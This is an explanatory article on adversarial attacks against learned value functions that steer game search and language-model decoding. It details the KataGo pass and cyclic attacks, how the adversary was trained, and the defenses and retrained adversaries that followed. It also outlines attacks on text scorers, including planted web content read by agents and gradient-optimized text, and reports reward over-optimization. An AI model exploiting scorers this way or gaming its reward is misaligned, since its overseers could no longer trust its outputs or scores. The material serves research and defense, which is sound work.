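# Adversarial attacks on learned value functions that steer search and text generation

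## How a learned value estimate steers generation, and what an attack on it is

A value function is a learned model that estimates how well things will turn out from a given point, such as a position in a board game, a half-written sentence, or a web page that a software agent has just opened. Many AI systems pair one with a policy, a model that proposes possible next moves, words or actions, and use the value function to help choose among them. Game programs use this arrangement to look ahead. Developers of language models use it to steer text toward a goal, such as politeness or a correct answer, without retraining the model that writes the text.

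Like any learned model, a value function is badly wrong on some inputs. Those inputs seldom come up in ordinary use, so the errors may hardly show. An adversarial attack deliberately produces them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained opponents to do this to KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. Other researchers have tried similar attacks on web agents and on models that score mathematical reasoning or chat responses. The damage one bad estimate can do depends on how the system uses it.

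### Policy and value function

KataGo's neural network produces two outputs for a Go position, such as one in the middle of a game with Black to move. The policy head gives every legal move a probability. It might give 0.6 to a move that rescues a threatened group, 0.2 to an invasion in the opposite corner, and divide the rest among the other moves. The value head estimates Black's chance of winning, say 0.7. KataGo learned both by playing itself, training the policy head to predict the moves its search favored and the value head to predict the result of the game.

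In text generation, the position is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, and a move is the next token (a word or part of one). *Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the task is to put a positive ending on a gloomy sentence that begins "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one ...". The policy gives the highest probability to "bad", which leads to a negative ending. A search that uses the value model to look a few tokens ahead chooses "person" instead, which leads to a positive one.

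A value estimate always predicts an outcome by assuming that the text or game will continue in a particular way. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) defines the value of a partial response as the average reward of the finished text if the original language model writes the rest. Similarly, KataGo's value head learned from games in which KataGo played both sides. The estimate can be accurate under that assumption and still be wrong when someone else chooses the next words or moves.

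### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) looks ahead by growing a tree of possible continuations, one node at a time. The usual measure of how much a game program searches is its number of visits, the search steps it spends on one move. Each visit starts at the current position and walks down the tree. At every node s along the way, the search takes the action a for which this quantity is largest:

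Q(s, a) + c · p(a | s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s′))

This is the PUCT rule in the form that Liu and colleagues use. Q(s, a) is the average value found so far by taking action a, and p(a | s) is the policy's probability for a. N(s) counts visits to the current node, and N(s′) counts visits to the node that a leads to. The constant c sets how much the search explores. The left-hand term favors actions with a high average value so far. The right-hand term favors actions with a high policy probability and few visits, and it shrinks as visits to an action accumulate.

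Suppose the search has passed through a node 100 times and c is 1. One move has a policy probability of 0.6, an average value of 0.50 and 60 visits, so its total is 0.50 + 0.6 × 10/61, or about 0.60. Another move has a policy probability of 0.1, an average value of 0.55 and nine visits, so its total is 0.55 + 0.1 × 10/10, or 0.65. The search visits the second move next because its total is higher.

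When the search reaches an unexplored node, the value model scores it once. That score travels back up the path, and each node above takes the visit-weighted average of the values below it. After the last visit, the program chooses a move by how often the search visited each option, not by the raw value estimates. Classic MCTS also plays each new position out to the end with a default policy. Liu and colleagues skip this step for speed, as recent Go programs do, so unless a line of play reaches an ending, the learned estimate is the only evidence of its value.

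If one leaf in a hundred is overvalued by 0.8, the average above it rises by only 0.008, so averaging protects well against isolated mistakes. It helps much less when the network overvalues a whole family of positions, because every leaf in the branch is then wrong in the same direction and further visits add more leaves with the same kind of error. The selection rule makes this somewhat worse by sending more visits to branches that look good. Search corrects the error only if it goes deep enough to reach positions that the network values correctly, or the end of the game.

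In Go, the search also has to choose moves for an opponent. At the opponent's nodes it reverses the rule and looks for the reply that is worst for its own side, using its own policy to estimate which replies are plausible. A strong reply that the policy rates as unlikely therefore receives few visits at first. Search over text usually has no opponent. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a single-agent version of what began as an adversarial method.

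PPO-MCTS, a method from Liu and colleagues, uses a value model to guide text generation. PPO, or proximal policy optimization, is a reinforcement-learning algorithm widely used to fit language models to human preferences. It trains a value model alongside the policy, and developers usually discard the value model afterwards. Liu and colleagues kept it and ran MCTS with both models. They also changed the standard search algorithm so that each new node's untried actions start with the node's own value instead of zero, because with PPO's large value scales, starting at zero nearly stopped exploration. When the task was to reverse a text's sentiment, the success rate was 34 percentage points higher for positive endings and 26 points higher for negative ones than with plain sampling from the same policy. Using the same value model to pick the best of 50 finished samples brought little or no gain.

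### Reweighting tokens

Tree search is slow, since every token requires many runs of the value model. A cheaper method changes the odds of the next token directly. The system samples each token with a probability proportional to

p(token) × exp(value / β)

where p(token) comes from the policy, the value is the estimate for the text with that token added, and β sets how much the value counts. A very large β leaves the policy as it was. A very small one hands the choice to the value function. (Notation varies. Mudgal and colleagues write λ for 1/β, and several other papers use the letter β for the multiplier itself, so that a large β there means strong steering.)

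The formula gives the token distribution that best balances a high expected value against closeness to the policy. Closeness is measured by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. The quantity to maximize is the expected value divided by β, minus the new distribution's divergence from the policy. This equals a constant minus the divergence between the new distribution and the reweighted one above. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the reweighted distribution is the unique best choice. Mudgal and colleagues prove this for the true value function. In practice the system has only an estimate, so the formula gives the best distribution for the estimate rather than for the true values.

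In a small example, the policy gives token A a probability of 0.9 and token B a probability of 0.1, A has value 0.2, and β is 0.25. A's weight is then 0.9 × exp(0.8), about 2.00. If the value function correctly assigns B a value of 0.1, B's weight is 0.1 × exp(0.4), about 0.15, and the system picks B about 7% of the time. If it wrongly assigns B a value of 0.9, B's weight is 0.1 × exp(3.6), about 3.66, and the system picks B about 65% of the time. Overrating B by 0.8 multiplies its odds by exp(3.2), or roughly 25. With β at 0.125, the same error would raise B's probability from about 5% to about 97%.

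Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) show in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* that if no token's value is off by more than η, the errors can shift at most tanh(η / 2β) of the total probability from some tokens to others. At β = 0.25, an error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 could shift about 20% of the probability, but only if the errors are all in the most damaging direction and the probability is divided among the tokens in the way that makes the shift largest.

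Their alternative is a hard threshold that discards every token whose estimated value falls below a cutoff and keeps the others at their original relative probabilities. With a cutoff of 0.15, a correct estimate removes B from the example. The inflated estimate keeps B, but at a probability of 10% instead of 65%. But an attacker who could also push the estimate for A below 0.15 would leave B as the only token. Einbinder and colleagues therefore claim an advantage only where the true values are far from the cutoff, which they are not in this example.

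Most systems also run the value model on only some of the possible tokens, which incidentally restricts an attacker. Scoring tens of thousands of tokens takes too much computation, so Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*, score only the k tokens that the policy rates most likely and give all the others the average of those scores. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) also scores only the top candidates. An attacker cannot promote a token outside that group by inflating that token's own estimate, because the value model does not score it.

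### Choosing among finished candidates

The simplest method, Best-of-N, scores only complete responses. The policy writes N responses, a model scores each one, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) divides generation-time steering into two broad families, token reweighting and this kind of selection.

In reweighting, a low probability always counts against a token, whereas in Best-of-N it only makes a candidate less likely to be sampled, and the highest-scoring sample wins however unlikely it was. If A and B from the example are two complete answers and the system draws twice, correct scores make it return B only when both draws are B, which happens 1% of the time. If B is overrated and scores above A, the system returns B whenever at least one draw is B, which happens 19% of the time. A larger N raises that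 chance further.

Some methods fall in between. Mudgal and colleagues sample several continuations of a fixed number of tokens, keep the one with the highest value, and repeat from there. They report the same reward as Best-of-N with up to ten times fewer samples. Beam search keeps several partial texts and drops the lowest-scoring ones each round. Here the scorer rates unfinished text repeatedly, so an overrated beginning can displace the alternatives before they are finished.

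### Value functions, reward models and process reward models

These methods rely on different kinds of scorers, and the literature uses their names loosely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) distinguishes them by what they predict and where in the text they make the prediction.

| Model | What it scores | When | Usual training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value function | The reward still to come | At any point in an unfinished text or game | Results of continuations by a given policy |
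| Reward model | The quality of a whole response | Once, at the end | Human preferences between responses, or known correct answers |
| Process reward model (PRM) | Whether a reasoning step is sound | At the end of each step | Labels on individual steps |

A process reward model (PRM) and a value function can score the same step differently. Suppose a student model makes a mistake in the second line of a mathematics solution but usually corrects it later. The PRM should mark that line as wrong, while the value function may rate the position highly because the final answer will probably be right. A correct step that leads to a dead end should get a high score from the PRM but a low one from the value function.

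Many PRMs nevertheless learn from labels based on whether a step leads to the right answer, because annotating steps by hand is expensive. Developers often have a model finish the solution several times from each step and record how often it succeeds. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, ran eight such completions per step and in one variant counted a step as correct if any of them succeeded. Such labels train a PRM to predict eventual success, as a value function does, although it is meant to judge whether the step itself is correct. On a test of locating the first error in a solution, a PRM trained on about 860,000 examples labeled from completions scored 40.1 out of 100, against 56.5 for one trained on about 264,000 human-labeled examples. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that some papers define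 PRMs as value-like estimators. Whether a high score on a flawed step is an error therefore depends on what the model was meant to predict.

Some systems take the opposite shortcut, which is also common, and use a scorer trained on complete responses to score fragments. ARGS, a token-level method that Einbinder and colleagues use as a comparison, can do this with an off-the-shelf reward model. Liu and colleagues criticize much of the earlier work for this mismatch, which gives the scorer unfamiliar inputs even without an attack.

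### Exploitability, access and adaptive attacks

In a game, a fixed player's exploitability exactly measures how vulnerable the player is. It is the payoff that the best possible opponent would earn against that player, minus the payoff the same opponent would earn against perfect play. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player picks rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, gaining an average of 0.25 per round. Against a perfect player, that opponent would average zero, so the exploitability is 0.25.

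*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) explains that finding the best reply to a fixed player requires going through the entire game tree. Nobody can do this for Go, which has around 10^172 possible positions. The paper instead trains an adversary by search and reinforcement learning and measures how well it does, which gives a lower bound on the player's exploitability. If the adversary wins, the player has a weakness of at least that size, but a loss proves very little because a better adversary might exist. To rule out opponents that are merely stronger, Wang and colleagues add the condition that the adversary should beat the victim but lose to some other player whom the victim can beat.

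Text generation has no equivalent of perfect play to compare against, so researchers usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of trials in which the attacker reaches a stated goal. Here too, a low rate can reflect either a robust system or a weak attack.

Such figures are hard to interpret unless we know what the attacker could see. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning partly by the attacker's knowledge, which is usually divided into three levels. With white-box access, the attacker can read the model's weights and calculate which small change to an input would raise the score fastest. With gray-box access, the attacker can't read the weights but can run the model on chosen inputs and see internal outputs, such as move probabilities and values. Wang and colleagues assume this level, which is available to anyone who can run a copy of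 the program. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the moves or the finished text, but can still build an attack on a similar model and hope it works on the target.

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker builds or retrains with the defense in place. Wang and colleagues, for example, patched KataGo against their first adversary and then trained another against the patched program. Testing a defense only against the attack that inspired it can show that the defense stops that attack, but not whether a new one would succeed.

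### Four routes to a blind spot

A blind spot is a kind of input on which the value function is badly wrong even after ordinary training. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a plausible account of where blind spots in text come from. The standard method samples responses from the original policy, scores each finished response, and trains the value function to predict that score from every earlier point in the text. The training data therefore covers only what the policy tends to write, and the estimates become unreliable outside that range. The paper's remedy is to use the improved value function to steer the next round of sampling, then train on the results. This widens the range toward better text, but not obviously toward text an attacker would choose.

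In a game, the attacker can be the victim's opponent, who makes half of the moves. Using only legal moves, it can spend a whole game maneuvering toward a position that the victim misjudges. The victim's search considers the attacker's replies, but it relies on the victim's own policy and value estimates, which may be wrong about the same positions.

An attacker can **plant content in the environment**, changing what the policy and value function read without altering either one. For example, a web agent scores possible actions after reading a page that an attacker may have written. Slides by Vassilev, who co-wrote the NIST taxonomy, mark documents, databases and the web as points of attack in a typical company chatbot. If a value function reads the same material, planted text can mislead it, whether or not the text also misleads the policy.

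**Text optimized against the scorer.** The attacker edits the text that the scorer reads and keeps whatever raises the score. White-box access makes this efficient. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) uses the same technique to steer a language model toward better answers, calculating which tokens would raise a reward model's score and inserting a few of them. An attacker can follow the same signal whether or not the answer improves. Raising the score does not show that a complete system would ever produce the text. For example, with values between 0 and 1 and β at 0.25, an error in a token's own value can multiply its odds by at most exp(4), about 55, so a token to which the policy gives one chance in a million stays very rare.

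**The generator's own search.** The remaining route needs no attacker. Suppose ten responses all have a true quality of 0.5, and the scorer's errors are random with a standard deviation of 0.1. The winner's score will average about 0.65, because picking the highest score also picks the largest upward error. Here the system only overestimates an adequate response. But if the scorer tends to overrate responses with a particular defect, selection favors that defect, and quality can fall while the score rises, which researchers call over-optimization. Han and colleagues saw this in training, where PPO did the searching. Its summaries earned higher rewards for conciseness than those of their own method, but GPT-4, used in place of human judges, rated them worse.

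## KataGo and the cyclic attack

KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang and colleagues attacked it. They estimate that its best network plays like a weak professional without search, and better than any human with about 128 or more visits per move. At 512 visits, its estimated rating is more than 600 Elo points above that of the world's top player, a gap at which the stronger side should win about 97% of games. The team trained two adversaries that beat this network even though both play Go badly. One wins by getting KataGo to end the game too early, and the other by capturing large ring-shaped groups of its stones.

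### The rules that matter here

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones of one color that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, or eyes, is permanently safe because the opponent cannot fill both at once. A group is dead when its owner can no longer prevent its capture, even if it is still on the board.

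A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Human players then agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Computer programs need an automatic rule. Under the rule in these experiments, a player scores one point for each of their own stones on the board and one for each empty point in a region that borders only their stones. The rule removes dead stones only where the surrounding player would provably keep the area without making another move. White, who moves second, gets 6.5 extra points.

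### Training an opponent against a frozen program

The adversary has gray-box access to KataGo, so it can query the network but not read its weights. During a game it can only place stones or pass. KataGo does not change throughout the attack.

KataGo learned by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues instead trained their adversary by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo, a procedure they call victim-play. They used only positions where it was the adversary's turn, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. The adversary's network started from random weights and was much smaller than KataGo's, with 6 blocks of layers instead of 40, so each evaluation took about a fiftieth of the computation.

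The adversary also needed a different kind of search. Ordinary MCTS predicts the opponent's replies from the program's own policy and value estimates, which makes sense when a program plays itself. But a search that expects good replies will undervalue a trap that works only because KataGo replies badly. Adversarial MCTS (A-MCTS) therefore applies the PUCT rule only on the adversary's turns. On KataGo's turns, it draws a move from KataGo's own policy head. If KataGo's policy gives a probability of 95% to ignoring a certain threat, about 95 of every 100 visits through that position explore what happens when KataGo ignores it. When averaging values, the search also excludes unfinished positions where KataGo is to move, so it uses only the adversary's estimates for its own turns and the results of finished games.

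This basic version, A-MCTS-S, predicts KataGo well when KataGo plays without search but underestimates it when it searches. A-MCTS-S++ also reproduces the way KataGo averages its policy over rotated and reflected copies of the board, but it did no better. A-MCTS-R, the most accurate version, runs a fresh KataGo search each time the tree reaches one of KataGo's turns, which multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits. A 600-visit search against a 4,096-visit victim would need on the order of two million evaluations per move. The team used the basic version for training and for most of the matches. Timbers and colleagues, working at the same time, also put the victim's policy inside the adversary's search.

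A randomly initialized player loses almost every game against a strong program, which makes it hard to learn what wins. Wang and colleagues therefore started the adversary against early networks from KataGo's published training history and moved it to a later one whenever its win rate passed 50%. For the second attack, they then let the final network search, starting at two visits per move and roughly doubling the number at each stage until it reached 131,072. The adversary had to win 75% of its games at each of these stages before moving on.

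The researchers also tracked how much computation each adversary used, to rule out wins that came merely from training longer or searching more deeply than KataGo.

### The pass attack

The first adversary takes one corner of the board and leaves nearly everything else to KataGo, but scatters a few stones through KataGo's area. A human would consider those stones dead. KataGo, apparently far ahead, passes, and the adversary ends the game by passing too. Under the computer rules, the scattered stones stay on the board, so the large empty region around them borders both colors and counts for neither player. The adversary wins with the points from its corner.

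The adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9%) when KataGo played without search. Training it took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo's network.

The value head was as wrong as the policy. Wang and colleagues examined 250 of these games, 247 of which KataGo lost. After KataGo's last move, its value head always put its chance of winning above 99.5%, and on average the network predicted a win by about 135 points, when KataGo was one move away from losing by about 86. The adversary's much smaller network estimated its own chance of winning at 98.6%, almost exactly the true rate, so a neural network can judge these positions. The team attributes KataGo's error to having seen very few positions like them in its games against itself.

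KataGo made a real error under the rules in force, although one that would rarely matter to a human opponent. One objection is that it only did what a sensible human would do, and would have won under human rules. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off KataGo's optional features for human-style play, and that the network receives the rules as part of its input. KataGo's creator, David Wu, estimated that games under the rules in force made up a few percent of the training data, or perhaps 10 to 20% counting versions of the rules that differ only in details that should not matter here.

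A small amount of search removes this vulnerability. When KataGo used 8 visits per move, the basic version of the attack won only 15% of games. A version that predicted KataGo's search with A-MCTS-R won 88% at 8 visits but only 8% at 16, and at 32 visits the attack no longer worked. Search probably helps because two passes end the game. A search that tries passing needs to look only one move further to reach a finished game, where it gets the actual result instead of an estimate.

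The team then patched KataGo's code so that the program may not pass until all its remaining legal moves lie inside territory it could keep without playing there again. The pass adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version. But the patch forces KataGo to play on in games that are clearly over, and it creates a new weakness in the rare standoffs where whichever side moves first loses stones and both should pass. Another adversary, which started from an early KataGo network's weights, learned to set up such standoffs. It beat the patched program but lost to the original.

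### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then repeated the training against the patched program. Training the new adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, though the adversary played fewer than 2% as many games as KataGo had. Much of this computation went to running KataGo's search in the later stages. A checkpoint from about halfway through, at 7.6% of KataGo's training computation, won 94% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

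The team's Go expert analyzed a typical game, in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move. The adversary's opening moves are poor, and before move 10 KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 90%. At move 20 the adversary starts a small group that is dead by normal standards. KataGo's stones surround it until they form a closed ring. From move 74, the adversary spends more than 100 moves building a second wall around the outside of the ring. KataGo could save the ring at any time up to move 188, with moves that even someone who had played for only a few months might find, but it plays elsewhere. After move 189 the ring can no longer escape, and KataGo loses the game as a result.

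The adversary used 600 visits per move in all of the following matches.

| KataGo's visits per move | Version of KataGo | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Original | 1,000 | 100% |
| No search | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | Original | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Original | 50 | 72% |

The results for the original and patched versions at 4,096 visits are similar, which shows that the attack does not depend on the patch. The figures for one million and ten million visits are much less certain because they come from only 50 games each. Their 95% confidence intervals run from about 69% to 91% and from about 58% to 84%, so the difference between them could easily be chance. To finish in a reasonable time, the team also ran these searches on 10 and 1,024 parallel threads, which tends to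 make a search somewhat weaker for the same number of visits.

The adversary's result depends almost entirely on whether it captures the ring. The project page *Cyclic attack* has eight sample games against KataGo at ten million visits. The adversary wins six, by 89.5 to 167.5 points, and loses the other two by 127.5 and 282.5. It gives up most of the board to set up the capture, so it has little left if the capture fails. On boards smaller than 12 × 12, it does not set up rings or win.

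### A value estimate that stays high until the capture

In the games KataGo loses, its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and then collapses, often one move before the adversary captures the ring. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's predictions at 4,096 visits with the actual results. The error was much larger in these losses than in KataGo's games against itself, and it returned to a normal level only 40 to 50 moves before the end. In some games the estimate swung wildly before settling on a loss. The adversary's estimates changed more slowly and were less confident.

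A wrong evaluation in a lost game does not prove that the ring caused the error, so the team also edited positions. In one position from a real game, they changed the color of a single stone, which broke the ring. The edit changed the score by at most one point and did not affect the best next moves or any group's liberties or safety. Many KataGo networks still gave the two positions very different evaluations. The error therefore depends on the closed shape, rather than on a general difficulty with large groups under attack.

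The team then compared the network's internal activations on such pairs of positions. Each layer computes a set of channels, each a map with one number for every point on the board. At layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the whole board depending on whether the ring was closed. Earlier layers showed nothing comparable. As a check, the team made a similar small edit to a position in which the ring was already broken, and the channels showed no such difference. The same channels also differed between the original network and a later one that Wu had trained partly on ring positions.

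These channels clearly respond to rings, but the error may begin elsewhere. The retrained network's activations differ clearly from the original's starting around layer 16, and especially at layers 21 and 22, as measured by the largest difference in each layer relative to the original network's largest activation there. Wang and colleagues suggest trying targeted changes to these channels, but they did not alter them to see whether the value estimate improved, which would test cause more directly.

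Wu hypothesizes that KataGo overcounts the liberties of a group whose stones form a ring. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer mostly combines information from neighboring points. The network could count a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone and adding each stone's liberties along the way. Along a line of stones, the total stops growing at the end. A ring has no end, so unless the network tracks which stones it has already counted, it adds the same liberties again on every lap. A ring with five liberties might then look as safe as one with fifteen. Closed rings in danger are rare in ordinary games, so KataGo's training would rarely have penalized the mistake.

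The hypothesis fits the editing experiment well, but convolution cannot be the whole explanation. According to the project page *Vision transformer*, the attack also works on a Go program built on a transformer, a network that can relate distant points on the board directly.

### Why more search helps only partly

A search can reach the refutation of a bad move and still rate the move highly. Suppose KataGo spends 4,096 visits on a move that loses its ring of stones. Ten of them reach the capture and return a value of 0.01, and the other 4,086 return 0.99. The average is (10 × 0.01 + 4,086 × 0.99) / 4,096, or about 0.988.

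A search would not normally stay in that state for long. On the opponent's turns, it favors the reply that is worst for KataGo. Once one reply returns 0.01 and the others 0.99, nearly every further visit to that position goes to the 0.01 reply, the refutation. Another 4,000 visits to the position would lower its average to about 0.5, and by then the search would probably have switched to a different move for KataGo. The failure therefore occurs only if the search rarely tries the refutation or reaches it too late to change its choice.

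If all the replies seem equally good, the search spreads its visits roughly in proportion to the policy's probabilities, so it first tries a reply with a probability of 0.001 after about 1,000 visits to that position.

Even then, trying the first move of the refutation may change nothing, because the value head rates the position at 0.99 until just before the capture. The search has to follow the whole sequence. If the capture takes four moves by the adversary and KataGo's policy gives each a probability of 10%, only one visit in 10,000 follows all four, even if KataGo's replies never vary. In a real game, KataGo can also delay the capture with threats elsewhere, so the search has to work through those lines too.

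The games fit this account. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary consistently beat KataGo without search but won almost no games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. It mostly attacked large groups that KataGo could still save until the move before the capture, so a search had to look only slightly ahead to detect the threat. The adversary began to beat stronger searches consistently near the end of its training, when it had learned to make captures unavoidable earlier. Wang and colleagues sampled 25 games that KataGo lost at low search and 25 that it lost at ten million visits, and counted the moves between KataGo's last chance to save the game and the capture. The average was 6.4 moves at low search and 8.4 at ten million visits.

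More search helped KataGo find the right move. The team's expert took ten positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits, each at the last point where it could still have won. KataGo chose a winning move in two of them with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000, and in eight with 500,000. Those games were against an earlier version of the adversary, which had trained only against victims with up to 256 visits. The final version created harder positions. In five positions from games that this version won against a victim with one million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

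The falling win rates in the table probably also somewhat overstate how much search protects KataGo, because the adversary's search models KataGo as playing without search. The adversary lost nine of its 50 games against KataGo at one million visits. In five of those losses, it had reached a winning position and then let the ring escape. A-MCTS-R found the winning move in all five once it gave its simulated KataGo enough visits, and in two of them 10 visits were enough. Part of the drop therefore comes from the adversary mispredicting KataGo's moves, which a better attack could avoid.

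Searching ten million visits already takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so search alone is not a practical defense. Wu instead retrained KataGo on ring positions, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that new cyclic adversaries beat the retrained networks too.

### The policy's share of the fault

Without search, KataGo chooses moves from its policy head and does not use its value head. The attacker's 100% win rates in those games therefore result from failures of the policy. Only the games with search show an attack on a system that uses its value function to choose moves.

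With search, either the policy head or the value head could in principle make up for the other's error. If the policy head gave the saving move a probability of 0.6 and the value head returned 0.99 for every position, the visits would follow the policy and KataGo would save its ring. If the value head instead gave low values to positions where the ring was in danger, the estimates for the other moves would fall, and a long enough search would switch to the saving move even if the policy head gave it a low probability. KataGo loses the ring when the policy head gives another move a higher probability and the value estimates don't steer the search away from that move.

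The two errors probably have a common origin, because both heads use the output of the same layers, including layer 26, and the policy head was trained to reproduce the choices of a search that relied on the value head. Wang and colleagues did not test either head with the other corrected, so their results cannot show more precisely how much each head contributed to the failure.

A blind spot can also stay hidden if the policy avoids the positions that expose it. As the adversary improved against KataGo's stronger networks, it did worse against an early, weak one playing without search. After reading the games, the team's expert suspected that the weak network was no better at judging the danger. But it made so many defensive moves when ahead, many of them unnecessary, that it often saved the group by accident.

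### Other programs and human players

Wang and colleagues also tested the adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman Go programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). These rates are low compared with those against KataGo, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs. The adversary was also handicapped because its search still predicted KataGo's moves instead of its actual opponent's.

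Human players adapted the attack better. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it by studying the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. The project page *Human games* reports that he also won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. On a public Go server, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available there, which was based on KataGo. In the game he lost, he still captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He also beat the bot after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would win virtually every game against any opponent. Other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt.

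Pelrine's wins are strong evidence that these programs share a weakness. He had only black-box access to the programs he played. His wins also show that the attack does not depend on exact sequences of moves, since a person could learn the general idea and adjust it to a different opponent.

The adversary itself loses to weak players. Tony Wang, a novice, beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and the pass adversary by more than 250 points in each of two games. The team also let the public play the cyclic adversary online for a month, and after more than 2,300 games it ranked about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. The adversary was again predicting KataGo's moves instead of a human's, so these results may slightly understate its strength. Wang and colleagues doubt that a more accurate model of its opponent would have helped it much, because its attack carried over poorly even between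 different KataGo networks.

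## Three attempts to defend Go programs

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* tests three defenses: Wu's retraining of KataGo on ring positions, nine rounds of attack and retraining, and a transformer-based network. Tseng and colleagues trained new adversaries against each defended program, using the same method and gray-box access as the original attack. All three programs lost to new adversaries, though some attacks worked only when the defended program searched little. The adversaries always used 600 visits per move, so the visit counts below are those of the defended program.

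### Three standards of robustness

Nobody can calculate the exploitability of a Go program, so the team uses three more practical standards.

The first is human robustness. In this test, an all-knowing observer can choose some of the program's moves for a person of ordinary skill to make instead. The program is not human-robust if that person, without knowing what happens later, would consistently and deliberately do much better than the program. The improvement must be deliberate because beginners often rush to capture stones that are already dead, which can stop a cyclic attack by accident.

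Training-compute robustness is the smallest amount of computation needed to produce an adversary that wins a given share of games while using no more computation per move than the victim. Since nobody can try every training method, a successful adversary only sets an upper limit on this amount. A copy of the program wins half of its games against the original, so the computation used to train the program is a trivial upper limit at the 50% level. The interesting adversaries take far less computation to train.

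Inference-compute robustness is how quickly a program's results against an adversary improve as it searches more. As a benchmark, the team measured how quickly the program improves against a copy of itself with a fixed number of visits. If its results against the adversary improve much more slowly than this benchmark, extra search does little to correct its mistakes.

### KataGo's training on ring positions

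Since December 2022, Wu has started some of KataGo's training games from hand-written ring positions. The share was 0.08% at first and grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players online found other kinds of ring. KataGo plays both sides from these positions, so its value head learns from games in which a ring is in danger, which ordinary self-play almost never produces.

This worked well against the original adversary. According to the project website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the May 2023 network beat it in 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1%) without search. The December 2023 network never lost to it. Retrained adversaries did much better.

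| KataGo network | Type of attack | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate | Further training, in V100 GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 1,155 |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 1,098 |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | Same adversary |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 1,697 |
| May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 293 |
| May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | Same adversary |

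The last column excludes the training of the earlier adversary that each adversary started from. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary against the May 2023 network, and Tseng and colleagues trained the others.

The cyclic adversary that beat the December 2023 network built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, whereas the original adversary had varied it. The team suspects that KataGo's new training had taught it to defend against many versions of the attack. In February 2024, Wu added positions from this adversary and the gift adversary to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 network, the cyclic adversary's win rate fell to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift adversary lost all 200 of its games at 512 visits.

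The team then retrained the adversary from May 2023 against the May 2024 network. The adversary learned to build larger, oblong rings. The training took 293 GPU-days. The team stopped it while the win rate was still rising because games against a victim with more visits had begun to take a lot of compute.

Pelrine, who had beaten KataGo with the original attack, also learned the new ones. With the narrow version, he needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's account of his games, reports that in the game he won, his last threat to the ring also threatened to cut off and capture other valuable stones. The move therefore looked natural even for a player with no interest in the ring. KataGo let him take those stones and then missed its last chance to save the ring. With the larger rings, he beat the same network on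 his third attempt, at 4,096 visits.

### The gift attack

The gift attack relies on the superko rule instead of a ring. The rule forbids any move that would recreate an earlier position of the whole board. In the attack, KataGo has one stone inside an area held by the adversary and adds a second next to it. The adversary captures both with a single stone. KataGo can't capture that stone in return, because doing so would leave the board exactly as it was before KataGo added its second stone, so it loses two stones and gets nothing back. The adversary sets up this exchange next to one of its dead groups, which then gets the second eye it needs to live.

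In one sample game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. From move 206 it repeatedly offered two stones in places where this did no harm. The same mistake then revived a dead group at the top of the board at move 344 and another on the left at move 366. The adversary won by 10.5 points.

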